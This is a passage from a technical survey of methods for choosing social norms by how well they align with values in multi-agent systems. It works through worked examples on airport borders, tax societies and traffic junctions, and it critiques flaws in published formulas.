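| Oblige cleaning rubbish in the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Oblige cleaning all rubbish in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Permit kicking rubbish aside | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A society that puts civility first should therefore oblige agents to clean up what lies in their way. If it puts timeliness first, it should instead permit them to kick it, since that norm scores highest, at 1.

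The size of the weights also affects the ranking. With equal weights, permission to kick scores highest, at 0 against −0.1 and −0.5. The duty to clean everything in sight scores higher than the more modest duty only if civility weighs more than five times as much as timeliness.

This method prevents some mistakes that hand-assigned links allow. A designer can no longer record that a duty to perform an action and a ban on it both promote the same value. The judgements are also easier to argue about, since people have views on how rude it is to kick rubbish into someone's path. But a designer or survey respondents still have to supply the numbers. If a designer judges that filling in a form is good for safety, a duty to fill in forms that nobody reads still gets a positive rate.

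Conventions raise a different problem because each judgement concerns a single action. Take Shoham and Tennenholtz's rule that every robot keeps to the right. Keeping right makes a robot safer only if the others do it too, so the action by itself is neutral and both judgements are zero. The rule therefore has a rate of zero for safety, even though it prevents every head-on collision. The designer could make keeping right praiseworthy by adding "the other robots keep right" to the action's circumstances, but that would describe a society that already has the convention, and the rule that establishes it would still get no credit.

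### Links measured by consequences

A rule that works only when everyone follows it is easier to assess by its results. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines a value as a preference between states of the world. Someone who values gender equality, for example, prefers a state with equal pay. The function $\mathrm{Prf}_v(s,s')$ measures, from −1 to 1, how much an agent prefers state *s′* to *s* with respect to value *v*. Two agents may have different preferences under the same value, so how well a norm aligns with a value is relative to an agent or to a group whose preferences the designer has combined.

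A norm changes which states an action leads to. Without taxes, payday adds a full salary to an employee's money, and with a 20 per cent income tax it adds 80 per cent of the salary. The alignment of norm *n* with value *v* is the average preference for the new state over the old one, taken over all the steps that the world can go through with the norm in force:

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{n,v}=\frac{\sum_{p\in P_n}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|}\mathrm{Prf}_v(p_{d-1},p_d)}{\sum_{p\in P_n}|p|}$$

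$P_n$ is the set of possible paths (sequences of states) when *n* applies, $|p|$ is the number of steps in path *p*, and $p_d$ is the state after *d* steps. There are usually too many paths to list, so a program samples some at random and stops each one after a fixed number of steps.

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies the formula to a car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", the car stays safe at every step, so nothing changes and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", the car can move to the unsafe state, which lowers the preference by 0.2, and from there to an accident, which lowers it by another 0.4. Barez and Torr put the average over the possible paths at about −0.22, so driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

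The comparison comes out right, but the zero is misleading if anyone reads it alone. It measures change and not the level of safety. A norm that left a wrecked car exactly where it was would also have an alignment of 0. If the preference is simply a difference between two grades, $f_v(s')-f_v(s)$, the intermediate states cancel out and the average over a path of *n* steps is

$$\frac{f_v(s_n)-f_v(s_0)}{n}$$

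Norms are therefore comparable as long as their paths start from the same state and have the same length. The number is little help in judging whether the starting state was good.

Sierra and colleagues test their formula on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other player earns nothing. They compare three candidate norms: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from a payoff of 0 or 3, 3 from a payoff of 6, and 5 from a payoff of 9. For each setting, the program sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds, in which the players chose at random from the moves open to them.

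How well a tax supports equality depends on how equality is defined. One definition uses only the gap between the players' total earnings, as a share of the larger total. When one player had a fixed move and the other chose at random, the incremental tax was best aligned with this kind of equality, and the flat tax did no better than no tax. For example, suppose one player always cooperates and the other defects in five rounds out of ten. Without tax they end with 30 and 75, a gap of 60 per cent. The flat tax reduces these totals to 20 and 50, but the gap is still 60 per cent. The incremental tax leaves them with 15 and 35, a gap of about 57 per cent.

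At the other extreme, Sierra and colleagues include an agent that prefers higher personal gain regardless of equality. When that agent always cooperates, having no tax is best and the incremental tax is worst. When both players choose randomly between the two moves, all three norms rank equally under every definition, because random play already treats the players equally on average.

Random play is a serious limitation because the theory assumes that norms work partly by changing incentives. Under the incremental tax, two cooperators keep 3 each, the same as two defectors. This removes the reward for mutual cooperation, and players who cared about their earnings would respond to that. Sierra and colleagues also weight every path equally, though they acknowledge that real agents do not choose all their actions with equal probability.

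### Searching for the best norms in a simulated society

If a program can measure alignment, it can also search for norms that increase it. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, leave adjustable numbers in the norms, such as a tax rate or the size of a fine, and let a program find the best settings. The designer first has to ground each value, which means turning it into something measurable in the situation at hand. In tax policy, for example, equality might mean a narrow spread of wealth. A function $f_v$ then grades each state from −1 to 1, and the alignment of a set of norms *N* is the expected grade of the final state:

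$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}=\mathbb{E}\left[f_v(\text{final state under } N)\right]$$

Their test case is a society of 200 simulated agents whose starting wealth is random between 0 and 100. At each step, the program divides them by wealth into five groups of 40, and every agent owes a tax on its wealth at its group's rate. The tax goes into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and then goes back to the groups in set shares. Ten agents always try to evade the tax, and any who are caught pay it plus a fine. The four norms that set these rules have twelve adjustable numbers in total: five tax rates, five shares of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most one half) and the size of the fine.

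Montes and Sierra grade equality as 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same wealth, to 1. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, so its grade is twice the proportion of evaders who are in the poorest fifth, minus 1. At the start, equality scores about 0.33. Fairness scores about −0.6, because we can expect only a fifth of the evaders to be in the poorest fifth.

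A genetic algorithm searches for high-scoring settings. It starts with random settings, runs 500 ten-step simulations of the society under each, combines the better-scoring settings into new ones, and repeats. The 2022 paper adds a search for norms that serve both values. It scores them by multiplying the two grades, with an adjustment so that two negative grades do not produce a positive score.

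| | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest fifth (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
| Chance of catching an evader (%) | 44 | 45 | 31 |
| Fine (%) | 61 | 56 | 77 |
| Alignment with its target | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

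An alignment of 0.95 with equality corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025, which is almost perfect equality. The norms achieve this by taxing the groups at fairly similar rates and returning the money roughly evenly. The norms the program found for fairness tax the two richest groups heavily, because undetected evaders rise into them. They send much of the money to the middle group, where most members obey the law. Hardly any money flows into or out of the poorest group, so evaders who land there stay there.

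The trade-off between the two values is also uneven. The best norms for equality score −0.28 on fairness, which means that only about 36 per cent of evaders end up in the poorest fifth, and some become the richest agents in the society. The best norms for fairness still score 0.60 on equality.

Montes and Sierra then measure each norm's contribution with the Shapley value from game theory. This is the average improvement in alignment when the norm is added, taken over every order in which the norms could come into force. An absent norm gets neutral settings, such as no tax or no fine. For equality, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the improvement and the remaining three norms for at most 0.08 each. For fairness, catching evaders contributes 0.46, the return of the money 0.45, the fine 0.41 and the tax rates 0.19. A fine has no effect unless somebody catches the evaders, so neither a designer's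 rate nor a judgement of single actions could produce figures like these.

The results also depend heavily on the grading function. It measures "fairness" only by where the evaders end up, so it did not penalise norms that make honest agents in the second-richest group lose 72 per cent of their wealth at each step before the fund pays anything back. Many people would call that unfair. The designer no longer chooses the rates of the norms but still has to define fairness, and a search will exploit whatever the definition leaves out.

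The simulated behaviour matters just as much. Evaders in this society try to evade at every step, however large the fine, so a fine takes their money but never deters them. Montes and Sierra chose this to keep the example simple, and their method allows more realistic agents. A real authority would want to know whether a fine would deter evasion before setting it. Similarly, a simulation of the border would show that unread forms do not improve safety only if somebody had programmed the simulated officers not to read them.

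*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) extends the tax society to as many as five values and to groups that hold different ones. It keeps a separate objective for each value instead of combining the values into one score. One set of norms counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every value and strictly better on at least one, so there can be several sets that no other set beats.

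They also warn against deriving norms directly from values, since a community may value equality and still let older people go to the front of a queue. Whether this custom conflicts with equality depends on how the designer grounds that value. It does if equality means equal waiting times, but it may support equality if the term means that nobody finds the wait much harder than anyone else does.

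### A test case: freedom

Safety and civility are goals that conduct can bring about. Freedom is harder to treat that way, and the formula based on judgements of actions gives a strange result for it. Let *c* be the action of crossing the border and *v* the value of free movement. Suppose, as in the airport example, that permitting people to cross promotes free movement:

$$\pi(v,\mathrm{Per}(c))>0$$

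The coherence condition says that permitting and obliging the same action cannot have rates of opposite sign:

$$\pi(v,\mathrm{Per}(c))\cdot\pi(v,\mathrm{Obl}(c))\ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(v,\mathrm{Obl}(c))\ge 0$$

So an obligation to cross cannot demote free movement. The linear formula leads to a stronger conclusion. Write *D* for half the difference between the two judgements of crossing. The obligation then has the rate *D* and the permission has the rate ε*D*. Since ε*D* is positive and ε is at most 1,

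$$\pi(v,\mathrm{Obl}(c))=D\ \ge\ \varepsilon D=\pi(v,\mathrm{Per}(c))$$

If crossing is wholly praiseworthy, not crossing is wholly blameworthy and ε is 0.5, the obligation to cross scores 1 and the permission to cross scores 0.5. The published method does not include this case, but the result follows from its definitions. A deportation order obliges someone to cross a border, but hardly anyone would say it promotes that person's free movement.

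Changing the judgements does not solve the problem. The two judgements cannot have the same sign, so crossing and staying cannot both be praiseworthy, although that might better reflect the traveller's freedom to choose. If both are neutral, every norm about crossing has a rate of zero, so even a ban on crossing counts as doing no harm to free movement.

The designer could also add "stay" as a separate action and permit both crossing and staying. If each gets the same judgements, the two permissions together score 2ε*D*, which beats the obligation's *D* if ε is above 0.5. But staying is the same as not crossing, so the designer would be inconsistent in praising "stay" but not "not crossing". Forced crossing would also still have a positive rate.

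The formula fits some uses of "free movement". An airport manager who means that passengers get through quickly could reasonably count an obligation to cross as at least as good as a permission. The formula becomes a problem when freedom means having options, because an option can matter to someone who never takes it.

Measuring a norm's consequences does not always show whether it supports freedom. In Montes and Sierra's model, norms restrict which changes of state are possible, but values grade only the states themselves. If 100 passengers all want to cross, they all end up on the far side whether the norm permits crossing or obliges it, so the final state gets the same grade. If one of them would rather stay, the outcomes differ, and a function that counts passengers who are where they want to be would score the permission 100 and the obligation 99. But that function measures satisfied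 wishes rather than freedom, so it would also score a locked gate 100 if all the passengers wanted to stay.

Freedom as having options therefore seems to need a function that looks at what the norms leave open. The simplest one counts:

$$F=\frac{\text{permitted options}-1}{\text{available options}-1}$$

When passengers have two options, crossing and staying, *F* is 1 if both are permitted and 0 if crossing is either obligatory or banned. The obligation and the ban reduce freedom equally, which seems right, but this violates the coherence condition, under which an obligation and a ban may not both demote the same value. Freedom worked the same way under Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws.

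Counting options can overstate freedom, since ten identical passport desks give a passenger hardly more freedom than one. The designer would therefore need to weight options by how much they differ and how much they matter. In a consequence-based model, the designer could include the permitted options in the description of each state and grade them along with the outcome. Safety at the border would then depend on what passengers do, and free movement would depend partly on what else they could have done.

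## Norm nets and the numerical choice of norms

Even when every norm has a rate for every value, a designer can't choose norms by their scores alone, because two norms that each score well may contradict each other or serve the same purpose. A norm net records these relations among the candidate norms so that a program can search for the best set.

### Where the relations came from

Norm nets grew out of programs that write norms while a system is running. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) describes one such program, IRON, using cars at a junction as an example. When cars collide, IRON adds a norm meant to prevent that kind of collision. Suppose one norm requires a car to stop if there are cars to its left, in front and to its right, and another requires it to stop if there are cars to its left and in front but none to its right. IRON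 can replace both with a general norm that requires the car to stop if there are cars to its left and in front, whether or not there is one to its right. It keeps all the norms in a network, links each general norm to the specific ones it covers, and marks the norms currently in force as active. If a general norm performs badly, IRON deactivates it and reactivates the specific ones.

General norms keep the rulebook short, but they can restrict drivers more than necessary. Two years later, in *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems*, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues examined the five norms that IRON's successor, SIMON, usually converged on. Together these norms stood for 18 specific constraints. One made cars give way to the left and another made them give way to the right, although when two cars meet, only one needs to stop.

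Their new program, LION, therefore learns two further relations between norms. Two norms are substitutable if a collision happens only when both drivers break the norm that applies to them, and complementary if a collision happens when either driver does. LION can learn these relations only because drivers sometimes disobey. The simulated cars broke norms 30 per cent of the time, and LION compared what happened when both drivers obeyed with what happened when only one did. If the outcomes nearly matched after at least 20 observations of each case, LION treated the norms as substitutable and dropped one of them. In 96 per cent of the simulations, LION's norms contained on average 90 per cent fewer substitutable pairs than SIMON's.

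Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, kept the generalisation and substitutability relations, left out complementarity and added a relation for norms that conflict. LION learned relations between norms from collisions, whereas the new method takes them from a regulatory authority that supposedly knows them already.

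### Sound norm systems

Formally, a norm net is a set of candidate norms *N* with three lists of pairs:

$$NN=\langle N,\{R_g,R_x,R_s\}\rangle$$

- Generalisation, $R_g$, links a norm to a narrower norm that it covers. A norm further up the same line is an ancestor.
- Exclusivity, $R_x$, links two norms that cannot both be in force.
- Substitutability, $R_s$, links two norms that are interchangeable. It carries along chains, so if A can replace B and B can replace C, then A and C also count as interchangeable.

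No pair may appear in more than one list. The rule about chains is new, since substitutability in LION was not transitive. It is also risky when norms are only roughly interchangeable, because a long chain may connect two norms with quite different purposes.

Any subset of *N* is a norm system. It is conflict-free if it contains no exclusive pair. It is non-redundant if it contains no two interchangeable norms and no norm that is a more general version of another. A sound norm system is both conflict-free and non-redundant.

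The airport border has five candidate norms:

| Short name | Norm |
|---|---|
| Free crossing | All passengers may cross the border with no further step |
| Passports | All passengers must register their passport |
| Forms for all | All passengers must fill in a form |
| Forms for locals | Local passengers must fill in a form |
| Forms for visitors | Visitors must fill in a form |

The net has "forms for all" in the middle, with arrows to it from the two narrower form norms below. Lines marked "exclusive" join free crossing to passports and to forms for all. The only other line, marked "substitutable", joins passports to forms for all, because either one lets the authority monitor who is crossing.

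Five norms have 32 subsets, including the empty set, and 13 of these are sound by the definition. The method adds a rule that a norm system may not contain all the narrower versions of a norm, since forms for locals and forms for visitors together amount to forms for all. Without this rule, free crossing plus both narrower form norms would count as sound. The rule leaves ten systems: the empty set, the five single norms, and the four pairs that combine either free crossing or passports with one of the narrower form norms.

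Serramia and colleagues give free crossing plus forms for locals as their example of a sound norm system. Under this pair, a local passenger may cross with no further step but must also fill in a form, which is a contradiction by the method's own standard. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues explain that free crossing excludes passport registration because the authority cannot require an action from passengers and also let them simply cross. They apply the same reasoning to forms for all. It applies equally to forms for locals, at least as far as locals are concerned, but the norm net does not mark free crossing and forms for locals as mutually exclusive. Soundness depends only on the relations recorded in the net, so the pair counts as sound.

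A more charitable reading treats the narrow duty as an exception, so that everyone may cross freely except locals, who fill in a form. This would also explain why free crossing conflicts only with the duty for everyone to fill in a form, since an exception that covers everybody would cancel the permission entirely. But a norm net cannot mark one norm as an exception to another, so an agent that received the two norms could not determine which one prevails.

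The substitutability list also lacks a line pairing passports with forms for locals, so a set containing both norms counts as sound, even though it makes locals do two things that the net describes as interchangeable. Here the regulator could not simply add the line. If passports were substitutable with both forms for all and forms for locals, the chain rule would make the two form norms substitutable with each other, but they are already in the generalisation list.

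*Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021), the doctoral thesis of the 2018 paper's first author, reduces how much of the norm net the designer has to draw by hand. The designer states which actions are incompatible, and the program derives the conflicts between norms. For example, two norms conflict if each permits or obliges one of two incompatible actions, or if one bans an action that the other permits. This catches contradictions that a tired regulator would miss, but the designer can still leave out a pair of incompatible actions. In the thesis's rubbish example, taking rubbish to the bin is incompatible with throwing it aside and with throwing it aside when nobody is near. The designer has to list both pairs, even though the second way of throwing it aside is a narrower version of the first.

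A simple check would have caught the problem in the airport case. Whenever a norm excludes a general norm but not one of its narrower versions, the program could prompt the regulator to check whether an exclusion is missing. The program should not add the exclusion automatically, because the omission is sometimes correct. For example, a permission to cycle in the park conflicts with a ban on all vehicles but not with a ban on lorries.

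### The integer program

Serramia and colleagues turn the choice of a norm system into an integer program, which is a standard kind of optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns. Each norm *i* gets a variable $x_i$, equal to 1 if the authority adopts the norm and 0 if it does not. The constraints are:

$$x_i+x_j\le 1 \quad\text{for every exclusive or interchangeable pair, and every norm with its ancestor or parent}$$

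$$\sum_{j\in \text{children}(i)}x_j\le |\text{children}(i)|-1 \quad\text{for every norm } i \text{ that has narrower versions}$$

$$\sum_i c_i x_i\le b$$

The first line stops the program from adopting two norms that the net marks as not to be adopted together. The second is the rule against adopting all the narrower versions at once. In the third, $c_i$ is the cost of norm *i* and *b* is the budget. If the authority must keep some norms already in force, it can fix their variables at 1. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest treating such norms as hard constraints.

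Among the systems that meet the constraints, the program looks for the one with the highest score:

$$\max\left[\frac{w_r}{R_{max}}\sum_i r_i x_i+w_c\left(y-\frac{1}{b}\sum_i c_i x_i\right)+\frac{w_v}{V_{max}}\sum_i u_i x_i\right]$$

The three parts reward representation, low cost and support for values. The authority sets their weights $w_r$, $w_c$ and $w_v$, which add up to 1. The variable *y* is 1 if the program adopts at least one norm and 0 otherwise, so adopting no norms earns no reward for low cost. The constants $R_{max}$ and $V_{max}$ are meant to bring the parts to a similar scale.

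Representation measures how much of the original list of proposals the chosen norms stand for. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues count it in two ways. "Inclusion power" counts a norm together with the norms it covers, so "forms for all" gets 3 and every other border norm gets 1. "Generalisation power" gives 1 to each norm that no other norm covers and divides a parent's value equally among its children, so the two narrower form norms get ½ each. $R_{max}$ is the total for the norms that no other norm covers, which is 5 by the first count and 3 by the second.

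Their example of costs shows how the first two parts work. Free crossing costs nothing, forms for all costs 5, and each of the other norms costs 2. The budget is 5, and representation and cost each have a weight of ½. By generalisation power, three of the systems score as follows:

$$\text{free crossing:}\quad \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot 1\approx 0.67$$

$$\text{free crossing + forms for locals:}\quad \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1.5}{3}+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac25\right)=0.55$$

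$$\text{passports:}\quad \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac25\right)\approx 0.47$$

The program first selects free crossing. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues then raise the cost of that norm to 6, because leaving passports unchecked might cause trouble with neighbouring countries. This exceeds the whole budget, so the program selects the passport norm instead.

The budget caps spending, but the program also divides every cost by it, so a larger budget makes the same cost count for less. Suppose free crossing still costs 6, but the program now uses inclusion power. With a budget of 5, forms for all scores 0.3 and passports scores 0.4. With a budget of 10, they score 0.55 and 0.5, and forms for all becomes the best choice. The authority could afford either norm under both budgets, so if it regards *b* as a spending limit, it may not expect the choice to change.

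### From ranked values to numbers

For the third part of the score, the program needs a number for each value. The regulator supplies a value system, meaning a set of values with an order of preference that may leave some pairs unranked. The program then gives each value *v* a utility:

$$u(v)=\varepsilon_v+\sum_{v'\in \text{children}(v)}u(v')$$

The children of *v* are the values immediately below it in the order, and $\varepsilon_v$ is a random number above 0 and at most 1. A preferred value therefore gets a higher utility than the values below it. As in the public civility game, a norm's value score, $u_i$, is the weighted sum of its promotion rates, here with the utilities as weights. $V_{max}$ is the sum of these scores over the candidate norms.

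The random numbers are meant to prevent ties, but they can also decide real conflicts between values. If the regulator ranks two values equally, the program orders them at random, with even chances. If the regulator leaves them unranked, the order depends on which random number is larger. At the airport, a society that cares equally about safety and free movement would get open or controlled borders at random. Serramia and colleagues describe this as fair to the two values, and over many decisions it might be. For a single border, the authority would probably rather know that its values do not determine the choice.

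Chance can matter even when the ranking is complete. Suppose a society ranks three values, one norm fully promotes the first, and a rival norm fully promotes the second and third. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the number the program draws for the value ranked $i$, the first norm scores $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3$ and its rival scores $\varepsilon_2+2\varepsilon_3$. The first norm wins only if $\varepsilon_1$ is larger than $\varepsilon_3$, which has a 50% chance of happening if the program draws both numbers in the same way. The 2017 version avoided this problem by giving each value 1 plus the utilities of all the values below it. The three values got 4, 2 and 1, so the first norm always won by 4 to 3.

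### How hard the problem is

With five norms, a person can check every subset. With 50 there are about 10¹⁵ subsets, and no known fast method works in all cases. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues show how hard the choice is by starting from the maximum independent set problem. Given a set of points, some joined by lines, the task is to find the largest group in which no two points are joined. If each point becomes a norm, each line becomes an exclusivity relation, and every norm has the same representation, then the largest conflict-free norm system is the largest such group. A fast method for choosing norms would therefore also solve the older problem quickly. That problem is NP-hard, so choosing norms is too.

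NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Serramia and colleagues tested this on 27,000 artificial norm nets, at first without values. They used nets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms, with ten generalisation structures, three levels of exclusivity and three budgets, and ran each combination 100 times. They solved them with CPLEX, a commercial solver, on an ordinary desktop processor. The hardest kinds of net took about 1.6 seconds on average with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000, and 280 seconds with 5,000.

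Nets with many generalisations and few exclusivities were the easiest to solve. Once the solver adopts a general norm, it can discard all the narrower norms beneath it, whereas an exclusivity often leads it to examine those narrower norms instead. The two effects are hard to separate in these tests because the generator added exclusivities whenever it had fewer generalisations. The budget's size made little difference.

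The researchers then added values to the hardest kind of net, which has no generalisations, and gave representation, cost and values equal weight. With 5,000 norms, linking norms to values at random raised the median time by about 14 per cent, from 199 seconds to 227. With 500 norms, the median did not change. Some arrangements even made large problems slightly faster to solve, because norms that supported only low-ranked values were easy to discard.

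In the later thesis, Serramia Amoros found that solving times varied more widely. Most problems with 500 norms took less than a second, and medium-difficulty problems with 5,000 norms took under a minute. But hard problems with more than 3,000 norms exceeded his one-hour limit. The hard cases had many incompatible pairs but relatively few relations overall, so the solver had a lot to check and could rule out little.

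These speeds are probably good enough for public consultations. Serramia and colleagues have in mind sites such as Parlement et Citoyens, where French citizens propose articles for new laws. By November 2017 it had gathered 1,411 proposals in 11 consultations. Drawing the net would take far longer than solving it. Even if the consultations were of equal size and people compared proposals only within each one, they would have to check about 90,000 pairs for conflict, overlap or generalisation. Serramia and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of relations to future work. Overlooking one pair is enough to let a contradiction through, as with the missing line in the airport example.

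### Checking the airport result

The 2018 paper applies the full method to a society that prefers free movement to safety and cares about nothing else, so $w_v$ is 1 and the other two weights are 0. Free crossing keeps its rates of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and the four duties each keep −1 for free movement and 1 for safety. Serramia and colleagues report two equally good answers, free crossing with forms for locals and free crossing with forms for visitors, but this result does not follow from the rates they state.

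Write $\varepsilon_F$ and $\varepsilon_S$ for the random numbers of free movement and safety. Safety has the utility $\varepsilon_S$, and free movement, which ranks above it, has $\varepsilon_F+\varepsilon_S$. The norms therefore score:

$$u(\text{free crossing})=(\varepsilon_F+\varepsilon_S)-\varepsilon_S=\varepsilon_F$$

$$u(\text{each duty})=-(\varepsilon_F+\varepsilon_S)+\varepsilon_S=-\varepsilon_F$$

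Adding a duty to free crossing lowers the total from $\varepsilon_F$ to 0, which is no better than having no norms, so free crossing alone should be the best choice.

The published pairs are optimal only if the program ignores demotion, as the 2017 version did. That version recorded only which values a norm promotes, and it gave free movement a utility of 2 and safety a utility of 1. Every norm promoted something, so adding a norm always raised the score, and free crossing plus one form norm scored highest, with 3. The 2018 paper introduces negative rates but reports the same two pairs. They may have been carried over from the 2017 version, or they may come from running the solver without the negative rates.

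The constant $V_{max}$ causes a worse problem. It is the sum of all five scores:

$$V_{max}=\varepsilon_F-4\varepsilon_F=-3\varepsilon_F$$

Dividing by a negative number reverses the order of the scores, so the program now looks for the norm system that serves the society's values worst. The table sets both random numbers to 1, which gives the same utilities as in 2017. The last column shows the quantity the solver maximises under the printed formula.

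| Norm system | Promotion only | With demotion | With demotion, divided by −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free crossing | 2 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Free crossing + forms for locals | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Passports | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Passports + forms for locals | 2 | −2 | 0.67 |

(Forms for visitors gives the same figures as forms for locals, and any duty alone gives the same figures as passports.)

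As printed, the formula selects passports plus a form for a society that puts free movement first. If the society puts safety first instead, free crossing scores −1, each duty scores 1, and $V_{max}$ is 3. Dividing by 3 produces the same last column, so the formula selects the same norms. In this example, the society's ranking of its values has no effect on the outcome.

The error remains when the other criteria count too, for example when all three have a weight of one third and generalisation power is used with the original costs and budget. For the society that prefers free movement, passports plus forms for locals then scores 0.46 and free crossing only 0.33, although free crossing costs nothing and suits that society best. The error would be harder for a reader to notice here, because the answer might look like a compromise between the criteria.

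The division can fail when $V_{max}$ is zero or slightly positive, as well as when it is negative. If free crossing and passports were the only candidates, their scores would cancel out and the program would have to divide by zero. If the positive scores only slightly outweighed the negative ones, $V_{max}$ would be tiny, and the value part would far outweigh representation and cost, regardless of the weights the authority had chosen.

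This could be repaired by setting $V_{max}$ to the sum of the scores' absolute values, which is 5 in the table's units. With equal weights, free crossing then scores 0.51, and the next highest option, free crossing plus a form norm, scores 0.37. Serramia Amoros avoids the problem in his thesis, where the program maximises value alignment alone, has no such constant, and excludes any norm whose score is zero or negative. With the border rates, a society that prefers free movement is then left with free crossing.

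The fault does not invalidate the 2018 timings as measurements of the problems that the solver received. But Serramia and colleagues set every promotion rate in those tests to 1, so $V_{max}$ was always positive, and neither the 27,000 runs without values nor the further set with them could have exposed the fault. A solver guarantees the best answer to the problem as encoded, but it does not detect whether the encoding reverses what the authority wanted.

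An authority that plans to rely on such a program should therefore solve a small case by hand, with at least one norm that harms a value, and compare the answer with the solver's. It should also reverse the ranking of the values and check whether the recommendation changes. In the airport example, this second check would have revealed the problem immediately. A proof that the encoding matches the intended problem is better still, and Serramia and colleagues give one for their 2020 method, which uses a ranking of values without numerical rates.

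## Choosing norms from a ranking of values alone

A border authority may know that its society puts free movement above safety without knowing how much more free movement matters. The 2018 integer program requires numbers for how strongly each norm promotes or demotes each value and for how much each value weighs. In 2020, Serramia and colleagues published a method that requires neither. The regulator draws the norm net as before, lists the values each norm promotes, and ranks the values.

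The ranking may contain ties, but it must cover every pair of values. A regulator who cannot compare safety with free movement therefore has to rank them as equal, which is a different judgement and can determine the result.

### Seven norms at the airport

The 2020 version of the border has seven candidate norms:

| Variable | Norm | Value it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | All passengers may cross the border freely | Free movement |
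| $x_2$ | All must show an identity card | Safety |
| $x_3$ | All must show a passport | Safety |
| $x_4$ | All must pass a security check | Safety |
| $x_5$ | All must fill in a customs form | Safety |
| $x_6$ | Foreigners must fill in a customs form | Safety |
| $x_7$ | Locals must fill in a customs form | Safety |

Free crossing excludes all six duties, including the two narrower form norms, so this net has the exclusions that the five-norm version lacked. The identity card and passport norms are substitutable, and the norm requiring a form from everyone generalises the two narrower form norms.

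Suppose the society puts free movement first, and the program gives free movement a utility of 2 and safety a utility of 1. Free crossing then scores 2 and each safety duty scores 1. The passport, the security check and the form required of everyone score 3 together, so the program selects these three duties even though the society prefers free movement. Serramia and colleagues conclude that adding utilities biases the choice towards values that many norms support.

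The example counts only promotion, which is a little unfair to the 2018 method. If it also counted demotion, free crossing would have the highest total, as it did in the five-norm version.

The bias is real, though, when the norms that serve the lower value do not harm the higher one. Suppose free movement ranks above safety, and one norm promotes free movement by obliging officers to open an extra passport lane at peak hours. Three other norms oblige the same officers to inspect the fire exits, the alarms and the first-aid kits at the same hours. The inspections promote safety and slow nobody down, but the officers cannot do both jobs, so the lane norm is incompatible with each inspection norm. The lane scores 2 and the three inspections together score 3. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues call norms like these inspections "mediocre" because they do not affect the most preferred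 value and score a little for promoting others. Enough mediocre norms can outweigh a norm that serves the top value, whatever the norms and values are.

### From ranked values to ranked norm systems

The new method starts by replacing each value with the set of norms that promote it. If free movement comes first, the set containing only the free-crossing norm ranks above the set of all six duties. This step ranks just two of the 128 possible subsets of the seven norms.

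The next step turns that partial ranking into a ranking of single norms. It uses lex-cel (short for lexicographic excellence), which Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti published in 2019. Lex-cel counts how many sets at each level of the ranking contain a given norm. It then compares the counts from the top level down, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then by their second. The 126 subsets that nobody has ranked share the bottom level. Each norm belongs to 64 of the 128 subsets, so the counts are

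$$\text{free crossing: } (1,0,63) \qquad \text{each duty: } (0,1,63)$$

Free crossing has the larger first number, so it ranks above every duty, and the duties tie with one another. Putting all the unranked sets at the bottom is harmless, because ordering the sets within the lowest level never changes a strict preference under lex-cel. Bernardi and colleagues proved that lex-cel is the only method with this property and three others, including that renaming the norms changes nothing.

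Finally, the method ranks all norm systems using anti-lex-cel, a function Serramia and colleagues devised that goes in the opposite direction, from single norms to sets. It sorts the norms into tiers of equal preference, counts how many from each tier a norm system contains, and compares the counts from the top tier down. Olympic medal tables usually work this way, so a country with one more gold than its rival ranks higher, however many silvers the rival has.

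| Norm system | Norms in top tier, second tier | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Free crossing, identity card, security check | 1, 2 | No |
| Free crossing | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Identity card, security check, form for all | 0, 3 | Yes |
| Passport, security check, form for all | 0, 3 | Yes |

The authority adopts the highest-ranked sound norm system. Free crossing excludes everything else, so the answer is free crossing alone.

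### Two axioms and a weight of seven

Serramia and colleagues state two axioms that a ranking of norm systems should satisfy, and prove that anti-lex-cel satisfies both:

- **Order dominance.** A single norm ranks above any set that contains only less preferred norms.
- **Size dominance.** Adding a norm never makes a norm system worse.

The second axiom depends on their assumption that every candidate norm is beneficial.

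Ranking every subset takes too long when there are many norms, so they convert the ranking into weights that a solver can use. A norm in tier *i* gets a weight of 1 plus the total weight of all the norms in lower tiers:

$$w_i = 1+\sum_{j>i} |\Xi_j|\,w_j$$

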